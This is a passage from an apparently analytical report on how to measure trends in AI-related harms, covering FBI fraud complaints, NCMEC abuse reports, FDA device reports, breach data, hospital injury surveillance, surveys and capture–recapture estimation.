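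Estimating the reporting share requires a second source of data. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active surveillance study found per 10,000 doses used. If the first figure were 1 and the second 20, the reporting share would be 5%. Repeating the comparison every few years would show whether the share had changed, but nobody has routine figures of this kind for AI.

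### Fraud complaints to the FBI

The largest official count of AI-related fraud comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first with a section on AI. Of about 1,009,000 complaints in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI, and those complainants reported losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for most of those losses.

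| Investment fraud, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Reported losses | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Average loss | $118,500 | $145,100 | |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI at all. This very loose definition would include a complaint from someone who put money into a fake fund that promised to trade with AI, even if the criminals used only a website and a telephone. It would also miss a complaint from someone who lost money to a cloned voice but never suspected that the voice was cloned.

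The FBI infers from total investment losses of $8.65 billion that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, since victims don't recognise a good fake. But the gap between that total and the $632 million in losses linked to AI doesn't demonstrate it, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters still worked without AI.

A smaller problem is that the AI-related complaints in the FBI's breakdown by type of crime add up to 13,496, which leaves almost 9,000 of the 22,364 without a listed type. Some of those may also concern investments, so 4,356 could be too low even as a count of investment complaints that mention AI.

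The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the values for those years are missing rather than zero, and none of these figures gives a trend. Investment-fraud complaints of all kinds rose from 47,919 in 2024 to 72,984 in 2025, but the FBI's figures can't show how much of that increase involved AI.

The 2026 figure will also need careful interpretation. Apart from complaints that mention AI mistakenly, the number of complaints mentioning AI is the number of victims of AI-assisted fraud, times the share who complain, times the share of those complainants who mention AI. Suppose there are 100,000 such victims in each of two years and 5% complain. If 30% of the complainants mention AI in the first year and 50% in the second, the count rises from 1,500 to 2,500 with no change in harm. Publicity about voice cloning raises the share who mention AI, but better voice clones lower it, so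 an improvement in the criminals' technology could make the official count fall.

### What the 4.8% figure can and cannot do

Mengesha and colleagues used the 4.8% complaint rate mentioned earlier to estimate how many people lost money to AI-assisted investment scams. In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with synthetic media. They multiplied this number by 20 to get about 1.24 million victims, but they add that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes. Applying the 4.8% rate to only the 4,356 complaints that mention AI gives about 91,000 victims.

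The 4.8% comes from *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), which uses surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Most of the complaints in that 4.8% went to local authorities or Better Business Bureaus. Fewer than 1% of victims complained to a state or federal authority, a group that includes the FBI. At that rate, each complaint would represent more than 100 victims instead of 21, and the 4,356 complaints would represent more than 435,000 victims.

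Neither multiplier can be right for large investment frauds. Dividing the $8.65 billion in reported investment losses by 4.8% gives $180 billion, and dividing it by 1% gives $865 billion. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that the FTC estimated the cost of all consumer fraud in 2024 at no more than $195.9 billion. People who lose their savings must complain far more often than people who buy a useless diet pill, and Anderson's surveys included many diet-pill buyers. Fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with about 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud.

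Published estimates of total losses vary just as widely. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, and ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* cites an FTC range for total losses of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, or about 4 to 34 times the reported amount, depending on the method. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the FBI's losses by about seven, according to beSpacific's summary of its report, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This turns the $893 million in AI-related losses into $6.3 billion. That sum is part of the $148 billion total, not "another $6.3 billion" on top of it as the summary says, because the AI label applies to complaints that the FBI has already counted under other headings.

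Multiplying reported losses by a fixed factor also adds no information about the trend. The Consumer Federation's estimate rose by 25.8% between 2024 and 2025, and the FBI's reported losses rose by 26%. The growth rates match because the estimate is a multiple of the FBI's figure.

Anderson's surveys offer some support for comparing complaints across years, since complaint rates hardly varied between 2005 and 2017. But the surveys predate generative AI, and a stable rate for each kind of fraud doesn't guarantee a stable overall rate if the mix of frauds changes. For example, if 20% of 1,000 debt-relief fraud victims complain and 1% of 9,000 weight-loss fraud victims do, there are 200 + 90 = 290 complaints. If the next year has 500 debt-relief victims and 13,500 weight-loss victims, the same rates produce 100 + 135 = 235 complaints. Complaints have fallen by 19% while the number of victims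 has risen by 40%. An analyst can avoid this error by tracking each type of fraud separately.

### AI-related child abuse reports

Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much one reporter can distort a total. US technology companies that become aware of such material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. At face value, these reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025.

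Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data it was considering for training AI models and finding matches with known abuse images. By the middle of the year, it had filed 380,000 of the nearly half a million AI-related reports from all sources, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS). Amazon said that none of its 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated material. The images showed real victims, but many people took the numbers as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated images.

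A reporting form was part of the cause. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that the form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", so a company that found an old photograph in a training set ticked the same box as one that caught a user making new images. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Some of the matches were not abuse material. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson says the company deliberately set its scanning threshold to include too much, which produced many false positives.

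NCMEC has since divided up the 2025 reports. The figures are minimums, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
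| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chats | 3,000 |
| Some link with AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000 |

Without Amazon, between 330,000 and 400,000 reports remain, depending on the rounding. That is still five or six times the 2024 total. But NCMEC's page breaks down only the 2025 figure, so readers can't use it to check whether any row grew. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines three of the rows into "more than 182,000" reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made material. About four-fifths of these come from the category without text prompts, so the total depends heavily on how companies classify what a user did with an uploaded file.

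The earlier growth is uncertain as well. NCMEC began tracking reports related to generative AI in January 2023, but companies could not flag a file as AI-generated on the reporting form until that October. Some of the rise between 2023 and 2024 may reflect a full year with the new option. Companies had also flagged only just over 11,000 images and videos by the end of 2025, while NCMEC's own staff had categorised more than 158,000 as AI-generated. If companies started labelling files as thoroughly as NCMEC does, their count would grow about 14-fold with no change in the material.

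Laws can also raise the number of reports without any rise in harm. In 2024 the REPORT Act required companies to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children, as they already had to do for abuse images. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC says that the law affected both figures and that it is only now beginning to see a more realistic volume of trafficking. The increases reflect better measurement and don't show that the crimes became more common.

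A count from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, is better evidence that AI-made material has increased. Its analysts view the material and record what they judge to be illegal and AI-made, so the count excludes old photographs in training sets. They found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The count depends on where analysts search, and one prolific forum can supply hundreds of files, but more searching alone is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 260-fold, especially in a year when video generators improved so much. Both organisations recorded an increase in 2025, but the foundation's videos and NCMEC's 1.5 million reports measure different things, and neither is a count of children harmed. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse material, which is a minimum.

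NCMEC's total of AI-related reports could soon fall even if children are no safer. If Amazon filed its training-data matches under a different heading, the total could drop by a million in a year. NCMEC says that Amazon's reporting had already improved in the early months of 2026.

### Reports about AI-enabled medical devices

The law requires medical device manufacturers to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

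A legal duty to report increases reporting only for events that someone recognises. If a surgeon's navigation screen shows an instrument in the wrong place and the patient bleeds, the operating team knows something went wrong. But if scan-reading software misses a small tumour, the patient may learn of it two years later, and by then neither the patient nor the doctor may connect it to the software. Reports therefore probably overrepresent sudden physical failures and underrepresent missed diagnoses, a central risk of AI that interprets images.

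Counting "AI device reports" also takes two steps. The analyst first matches device names in MAUDE with the FDA's list of AI-enabled products, then reads each matching report to see what failed, because a report about an AI-enabled scanner may concern only a broken cable. As more devices gain an AI feature, the number of matching reports will rise even if the feature never fails.

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before its maker added AI in 2021, and it received at least 100 in the four years or so afterwards. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is more than enough to justify an inquiry but does not establish that the AI made surgery more dangerous. The reports are unconfirmed, and a ninefold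 increase in the number of operations would produce the same rise even if the rate of harm stayed constant. An inquiry would need the number of operations in each period and, for each report, a judgement on whether the AI component was involved.

### A false decline in data breaches

The sources so far mostly exaggerate growth in harm, but the same weaknesses can also make harm appear to fall. Mengesha and colleagues found such a fall when they used Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* to examine whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were causing more breaches. Verizon, an American telecoms company, compiles the report from cases supplied by its own investigators, police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others, and the contributors change from year to year.

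Each column below covers November to October. The row for smaller firms is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total.

| Breaches in finance and insurance | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 1,000 or more employees | 117 | 50 |
| Smaller firms | 162 | 358 |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| Total | 927 | 1,300 |

In the first row, the count of breaches at large firms falls by 57%. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall more likely reflects noise and changes among the contributors than a real drop in attacks, and they decline to classify the trend.

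Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the two years. If breaches were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √(117 + 50) ≈ 13, but it was 67. Something systematic must have contributed. For example, a forensic firm that works for big banks may have stopped submitting data, or contributors may have recorded firm size less often for large clients. A real improvement is also possible, but these data can't distinguish it from such changes in reporting.

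The change in breaches at large firms depends on how many of the firms of unknown size were large. If none of them were in either year, the table's first row is right. If all of them were, large firms had 765 breaches in the first year and 942 in the second. The true change could therefore lie anywhere between a fall from 765 to 50 and a rise from 117 to 942. Those extremes are unrealistic, but the fall in the table would disappear if large firms made up none of the unknowns in the first year and only 8% in the second.

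Selection also affects the figures. In the second year, 96% of the recorded incidents at large firms were confirmed breaches, up from 87%. Attackers don't succeed that often. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that big financial firms deal with minor incidents internally and call in outside investigators mainly when data has been stolen, so failed attacks never reach Verizon. A bank that built a larger internal team could disappear from the data without suffering fewer attacks.

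The 40% rise in the sector total isn't reliable either. Across all industries, the confirmed breaches in Verizon's data grew by at least 80%, from 12,195 to more than 22,000, so finance and insurance made up a smaller share in the second year. If the overall growth came from new contributors of data, the sector's rise could have come from them too.

### Checks for a reporting artefact

An analyst can test for many of these problems with data that the collecting organisation already holds.

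The quickest way to check whether growth in reports depends on a single reporter is to remove the largest one and recalculate. For NCMEC's AI-related reports, this reduces the growth in 2025 from 22-fold to five- or six-fold. The check matters for NCMEC's CyberTipline in general, because five companies submitted more than 75% of its reports in 2025.

Comparing only the reporters who contributed in both years is more thorough. Suppose one contributor had supplied 80 of Verizon's 117 large-firm breaches in the first year and then left, while the others supplied 37 that year and 50 the next. Breaches from the continuing contributors would have risen by 35%, even though the total fell by 57%. Verizon could publish this comparison without naming anyone's clients. The comparison would still miss changes in what a continuing contributor submitted, so the analyst should also ask each large contributor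 about new software, staff or thresholds.

The chart should mark the dates when changes in laws, forms and definitions took effect. A sudden rise or fall at one of those dates, with little change before or after, suggests a change in reporting rather than in harm. Harm can also change suddenly, for example when a company releases a new image generator, so the analyst should check whether other categories on the same form changed too. The REPORT Act is a good test case because it applied to only two categories. If reports had jumped equally in categories the law didn't cover, something else would have been responsible.

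Splitting the count by severity and by group often exposes an artefact that the total conceals. The FBI's phishing figures, which cover fraudulent messages that ask for money, passwords or personal details, are a good example:

| Phishing complaints to the FBI | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 298,878 | 191,561 | −36% |
| Complaints from people aged 60 and over | 2,856 | 48,064 | × 17 |
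| Reported losses | $18.7 million | $215.8 million | × 11.5 |

The 36% fall in phishing complaints in the first row is no evidence that phishing is doing less harm. Losses were more than eleven times higher in 2025 than in 2023, and the two years are not comparable. People aged 60 and over filed 1% of the complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025, and criminals can't have changed their targets that much in two years. Complainants don't have to give their age, so many 2023 complaints may have come without one. The FBI may also have changed how it sorts complaints into types.

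## Estimating harm from samples, as injury surveillance does

Complaints and official reports exist only because someone chose or was required to file them. A country can also estimate injuries without these reports. It picks a sample of the places where injured people are treated, has staff search every record there, and scales the result up to the whole population. Public-health agencies call this kind of continuous, systematic data collection surveillance. It suits injuries because badly hurt people go to hospital whether or not they want to complain about a product.

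### How NEISS finds its cases

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has run the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) for about five decades. NEISS uses a probability sample of hospitals, which means that every eligible hospital had a known chance of selection. According to CPSC's notes on the estimates, a hospital is eligible if it has at least six beds and an emergency department. Statisticians group these hospitals by number of emergency visits, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and take location into account so that the sample isn't concentrated in one region. The current design has 100 hospitals, out of more than 5,000 in the country.

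CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes how a coordinator at each hospital reviews all of the day's emergency records and picks out the injuries that involve a consumer product. The coordinator gives each product a code from a list of hundreds, which has separate codes for walk-behind and riding mowers. The coordinator also records the patient's age, the diagnosis, the injured body part, where the injury happened, and a short account of the incident. The software rejects impossible entries, such as a concussion of the foot.

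This takes a lot of labour. In its *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*, CPSC expected staff to read about 4.5 million emergency records in 2025, at roughly 30 seconds each, and to find about 450,000 product injuries among them. Even so, the whole system costs about $9.4 million a year, which is little by government standards. Half of the 2023 records reached the agency within a week of treatment, and 90% within 52 days.

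For injury surveillance to capture a cut hand, the patient has to come to an emergency department and someone there has to write down how the injury happened. The patient doesn't have to blame the knife or know that an agency collects such cases.

### From cases to a national estimate

Each case in the sample has a weight, which is roughly the number of hospitals in the country that its own hospital stands for. Here is an invented year of injuries from folding garden chairs:

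| Hospital group | Hospitals in the country | Hospitals in the sample | Weight | Cases found | Estimated injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,000 | 30 | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Large | 600 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Children's | 50 | 10 | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 4,650 | 80 | | 400 | 11,000 |

The sample contains 400 cases, which give a national estimate of 11,000 injuries. Half of the cases come from children's hospitals, but those cases represent only about a tenth of the estimated injuries. If those hospitals recorded 100 more cases the next year, the raw count would rise by 25% and the estimate by less than 5%. CPSC therefore warns users not to compare raw case counts.

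A different draw of 80 hospitals would have given a different estimate. The usual measure of this sampling error is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard error divided by the estimate. If chair injuries were scattered independently across the country, the CV in this example would be about 7%. In practice it will be higher, because a hospital near a beach may treat dozens of chair injuries while another treats none. With a CV of 12%, the 95% confidence interval is

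11,000 ± 1.96 × 11,000 × 0.12 = 11,000 ± 2,587

or about 8,400 to 13,600. An estimate of 9,500 the following year would look like a fall of 14%, but it would be well inside the range that chance could produce.

CPSC's website doesn't show an estimate that is below 1,200, is based on fewer than 20 cases, or has a coefficient of variation (CV) above 33%. At a CV of 33%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 65% either side of the estimate. The same rule would leave many AI harms without a published estimate, including a chatbot failure that sent 1,000 Americans a year to emergency departments.

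Harms that cluster in a few places are especially hard to estimate this way. In *About Nonfatal Injury Data*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises against using NEISS hospitals to estimate how common firearm injuries are, because these injuries follow distinct geographic patterns and the number of hospitals is small. Driverless taxis would pose the same problem. They operate in a limited number of cities, so a national estimate of the injuries they cause would depend heavily on whether the sample included hospitals in those cities.

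### What "product involved" means

CPSC says its estimates cover injuries "associated with (but not necessarily caused by)" a product. An injury counts as a skateboard injury whether the skateboard lost a wheel or someone tripped over it in the hall. To learn about causes, investigators contact patients or their relatives. They select about 7,000 NEISS cases a year and complete about 750 investigations, fewer than one for every 500 product injuries that coders record.

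The product code can be wrong because the coder knows only what the emergency staff wrote, and "scooter" might mean a child's kick scooter or a powered one. Tark (2026), in *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns*, compared the codes for 2024 scooter injuries with the scooter types that investigators verified. An agency publishing a trend in AI injuries would need to check its own codes the same way.

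A code for "AI involved" would have the same limited meaning. It would apply to a patient who discussed suicide with a chatbot before taking an overdose, even if the chatbot had urged the patient to call for help.

NEISS also covers only one level of medical care. *Monitoring Injuries Associated with Mandated Children's Products in Australia* looked at 202 emergency visits for baby-walker injuries between 1999 and 2014 and found that 82% of the children were not admitted to hospital, so admissions data would have missed them. Similarly, NEISS misses people who see a family doctor, treat themselves or die before they reach a hospital.

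### The state of NEISS at the end of 2026

NEISS has lost much of its scope since early 2025, and CPSC is about to replace the way it works. The sample was already incomplete in January 2025, when 77 of the 100 hospitals in the design were taking part. Of the 23 missing hospitals, 12 were small.

Since 2000 the CDC had used the same hospitals to collect data on injuries of every kind, including assaults, road crashes and self-harm. Carrier Management (2025) reported in April that firings at the CDC had ended this All Injury Program, and quoted a source who expected data collection to shrink by 20% to 65%. CPSC had planned for the programme to supply about 700,000 of that year's 1.15 million cases, including 38,000 of self-inflicted violence. A researcher would look for mentions of chatbots in these self-harm records. The remaining data are of little use for that purpose because CPSC's coding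 manual excludes suicide attempts by adults.

The agency has also shrunk. In *Modernization or Misstep*, a critical account for the Consumer Federation of America, Griffin (2026) notes that President Trump fired the three Democratic commissioners and that one in five career staff left within 16 months.

In July 2026 CPSC (2026) announced a remodelled system, NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. By the announcement, the old system had shrunk to about 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states. The new one is meant to have 100 hospitals across all 50 states. A contractor, Konza Health, will extract electronic records automatically, filter them and pass on what CPSC needs. *CPSC's NEISS Overhaul*, an analysis by the law firm Burr & Forman, puts the volume at about 2 million records a year, up from 400,000.

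More hospitals and more cases should reduce sampling error. Manual coding, the old method, still produces tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). But the trained coders who decided what counted as a product injury will be gone. A diagnosis code for a broken wrist doesn't show that a skateboard was involved, so the new software will have to find the product elsewhere in the record.

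It is also unclear which hospitals will take part. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* that officials were pressing hospitals to give the contractor identifiable records of all emergency patients, and that the contractor had called participation mandatory. CPSC's acting chairman then told reporters that it was voluntary. The agency declined to say how many hospitals had agreed, but some have refused. Four members of Congress demanded answers about the programme in a November 2026 letter, which the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky described as a call to halt the programme. If the hospitals that refuse treat different kinds of patients from those that join, a larger sample won't correct the resulting bias.

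The main danger for measuring trends is a break in the series. When CPSC last redrew its sample, it ran the old and new samples side by side throughout 2024. Each had 77 hospitals, and 69 were in both. By comparing the two sets of estimates, the agency could adjust the earlier years to match the new sample. It did not mention a similar overlap when it announced NEISS-R. Without one, an analyst who sees chair injuries jump in 2027 won't know whether more people were injured or the software found more of the injuries.

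### Baby walkers

A baby walker is a seat on wheels that lets infants who can't yet walk push themselves around the house. It can reach four feet per second, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018), and the most common serious accident is a fall down the stairs. NEISS recorded these injuries before, during and after a series of safety measures. Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues used NEISS data in *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (2018) to study walker injuries among children younger than 15 months from 1990 to 2014.

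The rates below assume about 5 million American children of that age throughout, based on roughly 4 million births a year.

| Year | Estimated injuries | Per 1,000 children under 15 months | Safety measures around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20,650 | 4.1 | |
| 1992 | 25,700 | 5.1 | Campaigners petition CPSC for a ban |
| 1995 | 20,100 | 4.0 | |
| 1999 | 8,800 | 1.8 | Voluntary standard covers stair falls from 1997 |
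| 2003 | 3,201 | 0.6 | Paediatricians call for a ban in 2001 |
| 2005 | 2,600 | 0.5 | |
| 2014 | 1,995 | 0.4 | Mandatory federal standard from 2010 |

The counts for 1990, 2003 and 2014 are from Sims and colleagues, as reported in MDedge's *Decline of infant walker–related injuries continues*. Those for 1992 and 2005 are from CPSC itself. The two counts in between are second-hand, from *The Reasons and Associated Injuries Related to Baby Walkers Use Among Children*, a Saudi study that quotes NEISS figures. The sources may have handled the data slightly differently, but that could not produce a tenfold fall.

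The number of births hardly changed, so it can't explain the decline. A change in measurement is a more serious possibility. CPSC redrew its sample of hospitals in 1997, the same year the voluntary standard began to cover stair falls, and the new sample could have distorted the comparison between 1995 and 1999. But injuries fell another 64% between 1999 and 2003, when the sample design stayed the same.

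A third explanation is that parents stopped using walkers. Sims and colleagues point to the growing popularity of stationary activity centres, in which a baby can bounce and turn but not roll away. They also credit public awareness after the 1992 petition and the improved voluntary standard. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of walkers in use, but the Saudi study cites American sales of more than 600,000 in 2005, so walkers had not disappeared.

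The types of injury offer an indirect test. If babies simply spent less time in walkers, stair falls and other walker injuries, such as burns from hot objects within reach, should have declined by about the same proportion. They didn't. Stair falls made up more than 80% of the injuries in 1990–1996 but only 41% in 2010–2014. Applying those shares to the totals gives:

| | 1990 | Yearly average, 2010–2014 | Change |
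|---|---|---|---|
| Stair falls | at least 16,500 | about 890 | −95% |
| Other walker injuries | at most 4,100 | about 1,280 | −69% at most |

Reduced use and greater general care could therefore explain a decline of up to about two-thirds. Something specific to stairs must have caused the rest. The redesigned walkers are the obvious candidate, because the 1997 standard was written to prevent falls down stairs. CPSC also knew of two deaths in walkers between 2001 and 2003, both in models that didn't meet the stair-fall requirements. But families installing stair gates would have produced the same pattern, so we can't attribute all of the remaining decline to the standard.

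The timing also makes the standard a more likely cause of the decline than the publicity. There were still 20,100 injuries in 1995, three years after the petition, and the number had more than halved by 1999.

The evidence that the mandatory standard of 2010 reduced injuries is weaker. Injuries fell by 23%, from an average of 2,801 a year in 2006–2009 to 2,165 in 2010–2014. But they had already been declining, and Sims and colleagues note that old walkers were also disappearing from homes. Their results also show how much sampling error matters once a harm has become uncommon. The 38% fall between the single years 2003 and 2014 was not statistically significant, but the 23% fall was, because it compared averages over several years.

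### Searching medical records for chatbots

NEISS could in principle record AI involvement as it records mowers. In 2019 CPSC added fields for whether alcohol or drugs were involved in an injury, and a field for AI would be no harder to add. But emergency department staff would have to ask patients what they had been typing to a chatbot, whereas a doctor can usually see or smell alcohol.

Psychiatric staff are more likely to ask, and their notes are longer. At Aarhus University in Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the electronic records of patients in the psychiatric services of one Danish region. The records covered nearly 54,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers looked for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost reports the results:

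| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients whose records the team searched | nearly 54,000 |
| Notes that mentioned a chatbot | 181 |
| Patients those notes concerned | 126 |
| Patients with potentially harmful consequences | 38 |
| Of these, patients whose delusions worsened | 11 |

Two researchers read every note independently and discussed any disagreements. This method is much closer to surveillance than a news search is, because the team started from a defined group of patients and nobody had to file a report. By contrast, the OECD's news-based monitor has one entry for the entire study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), although it concerns 38 people.

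Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 7 cases per 10,000 patients, which is a minimum for potentially harmful use. It can't be converted to a rate among chatbot users, because the records don't show how many of the 54,000 used one. The risk of using a chatbot isn't 38 out of 126 either, because staff are more likely to write about a patient's chatbot use when it worries them. Without a comparison group, the notes also can't establish that the chatbot made anyone worse.

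Aarhus University's *New research* describes a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful use. Østergaard, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology, and suspects that the cases found are "the tip of the iceberg". If most cases never reach the notes, greater staff awareness could greatly increase the number recorded without any change among the patients.

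A second, smaller sample could measure that gap. Suppose researchers interview 1,000 of the 54,000 patients, chosen at random, and find that 10 have suffered such consequences. That suggests 540 cases in the whole group, of which the search found 38, or 7%. With only 10 cases, the true number could be from about 260 to 990, so the 7% is very rough. Still, repeating the interviews every year would show whether a large rise in cases found in the notes came from better record-keeping.

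### Asking people directly

Many AI harms produce no medical record, and some victims never tell any organisation. Victimisation surveys reach such people by asking a probability sample of the population what has happened to them. Criminologists have long used these surveys to count crimes that victims don't report to the police.

The questions should describe an event rather than a technology. Most people can answer "In the past 12 months, has anyone made or shared a fake sexual picture or video of you?", but far fewer can say whether the person who did it used AI. The estimate will then include fakes made with ordinary photo-editing software, which is a smaller problem for tracking the harm than for tracking AI's part in it. Surveys also can't measure harms that victims never notice, such as unfair rejection by a hiring algorithm.

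Keeping a survey's wording the same is more important for measuring change than making it perfect. People tend to misremember dates and include events from 14 or 15 months ago in "the past 12 months". If they do so to the same extent every year, the error mostly cancels when years are compared, just as a constant reporting share does. The US government's crime victimisation survey introduced a new questionnaire in 1992, and its estimates of violent crime jumped because the new questions were better at prompting people's memories. If an AI survey improved its questions every year, the new wording would distort every year-to-year comparison.

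The consumer fraud surveys that Anderson analysed could serve as a baseline from before generative AI. A new round with the same questions would show whether people have become more likely to be defrauded since the last round in 2017, but not how much of any change was due to AI.

Detecting a decline in a rare harm requires very large surveys. The sample sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting a fall between two surveys at the usual 5% significance level, if both are simple random samples.

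| People affected at first | Size of each survey if the harm halves | Size of each survey if it falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 430 | 3,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 353,000 |

If a harm affects 1 person in 1,000, an opinion poll of 2,000 people would include two victims on average. About one such poll in seven would include none by chance, and a newspaper could then report that the harm had vanished. Even with 47,000 people in each survey, if the harm halved between two surveys, the number of victims found would fall from about 47 to about 24. Real surveys usually need to be larger still, because they interview people in clusters or give some respondents more weight than others.

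When a harm is rare, careless answers distort the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose 1 in 200 respondents who weren't affected say yes by mistake. The survey of 47,000 people then gets about 235 false yeses on top of the 47 true ones. If the harm halves, the total falls from 282 to 258, or by 8%, and the researchers will probably miss the decline. A larger sample doesn't remove this error, but follow-up questions help, such as asking everyone who says yes to describe what happened.

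Surveying only the people most at risk is cheaper. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 adults but 1 in 100 teenage girls, interviewing 4,700 girls in each round is enough to detect a halving of the rate among them. The result can't be applied to older women or boys, but it may be the figure a school authority needs most.

### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see what proportion have marks.

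Suppose that a city wants to know how many people were injured by delivery robots last year. Hospitals have a list of 60 people and the police have a list of 40, and 12 people are on both. The hospitals therefore have 12 of the 40 people whom the police know about, or 30%. If they have the same share of all the injured, their 60 cases are 30% of the total:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different people, so about 112 are missing from both. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 191 people, with a 95% interval from about 117 to 265.

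The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that both lists use the same case definition and cover the same period, and that names can be matched correctly. If anonymised records hide half of the 12 matches, the estimate doubles to 400.

It is tempting to apply this method to two AI incident trackers, such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. But both get much of their material from the press. Imagine 200 harmful events, of which newspapers cover 50. One tracker picks up 40 of those 50 and the other picks up 30, without looking at each other's work, so that 24 are in both. The estimate is

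40 × 30 / 24 = 50

This estimate is the number of events that newspapers covered, and the 150 they didn't cover have no effect on it. The estimated trend would also be wrong. If newspapers covered only 25 of 200 events the next year, the two trackers might have 20 and 15 cases with 12 in common. The estimate would then fall from 50 to 25, and an analyst would report that harm had halved when it hadn't changed.

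Lists can also overlap too little. If child victims of fake sexual images mostly contact a hotline and adult victims mostly contact the police, hardly anyone will be on both lists and the estimate will be far too high. Analysing each age group separately reduces this error, as long as some people in each group are on both lists.

The most promising pairs are lists compiled for different purposes, such as ambulance records and insurance claims for robot injuries, or a school's disciplinary files and an anonymous hotline for fake images of pupils, if the hotline keeps enough detail for matching. Even these lists are seldom independent, because severe cases tend to end up on every list, which makes the estimate too low. With a third list, statisticians can estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other, but a third tracker built from the same newspapers wouldn't help, because it would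 miss the same 150 events.

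## Measuring exposure: how much AI is used, and by whom

Hospital samples and surveys can estimate how many people are harmed, but calculating a rate also requires a count of the occasions when harm could have occurred. For most AI systems, that count is harder to obtain than the number of harms. Analysts must also choose a denominator, since chatbot use can be counted in messages, conversations, hours or users. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures rather than a correction to make afterwards. An analyst who changes the denominator is measuring something different, and may reach the opposite conclusion about whether harm is declining.

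### Three denominators for one hospital

Santoro describes three possible units for measuring exposure to AI in health care. The smallest is the model output, which includes every prediction, risk score or alert, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, in which a clinician responds to the system's recommendation. The third is the patient encounter, which counts if an AI system was active in it in any way.

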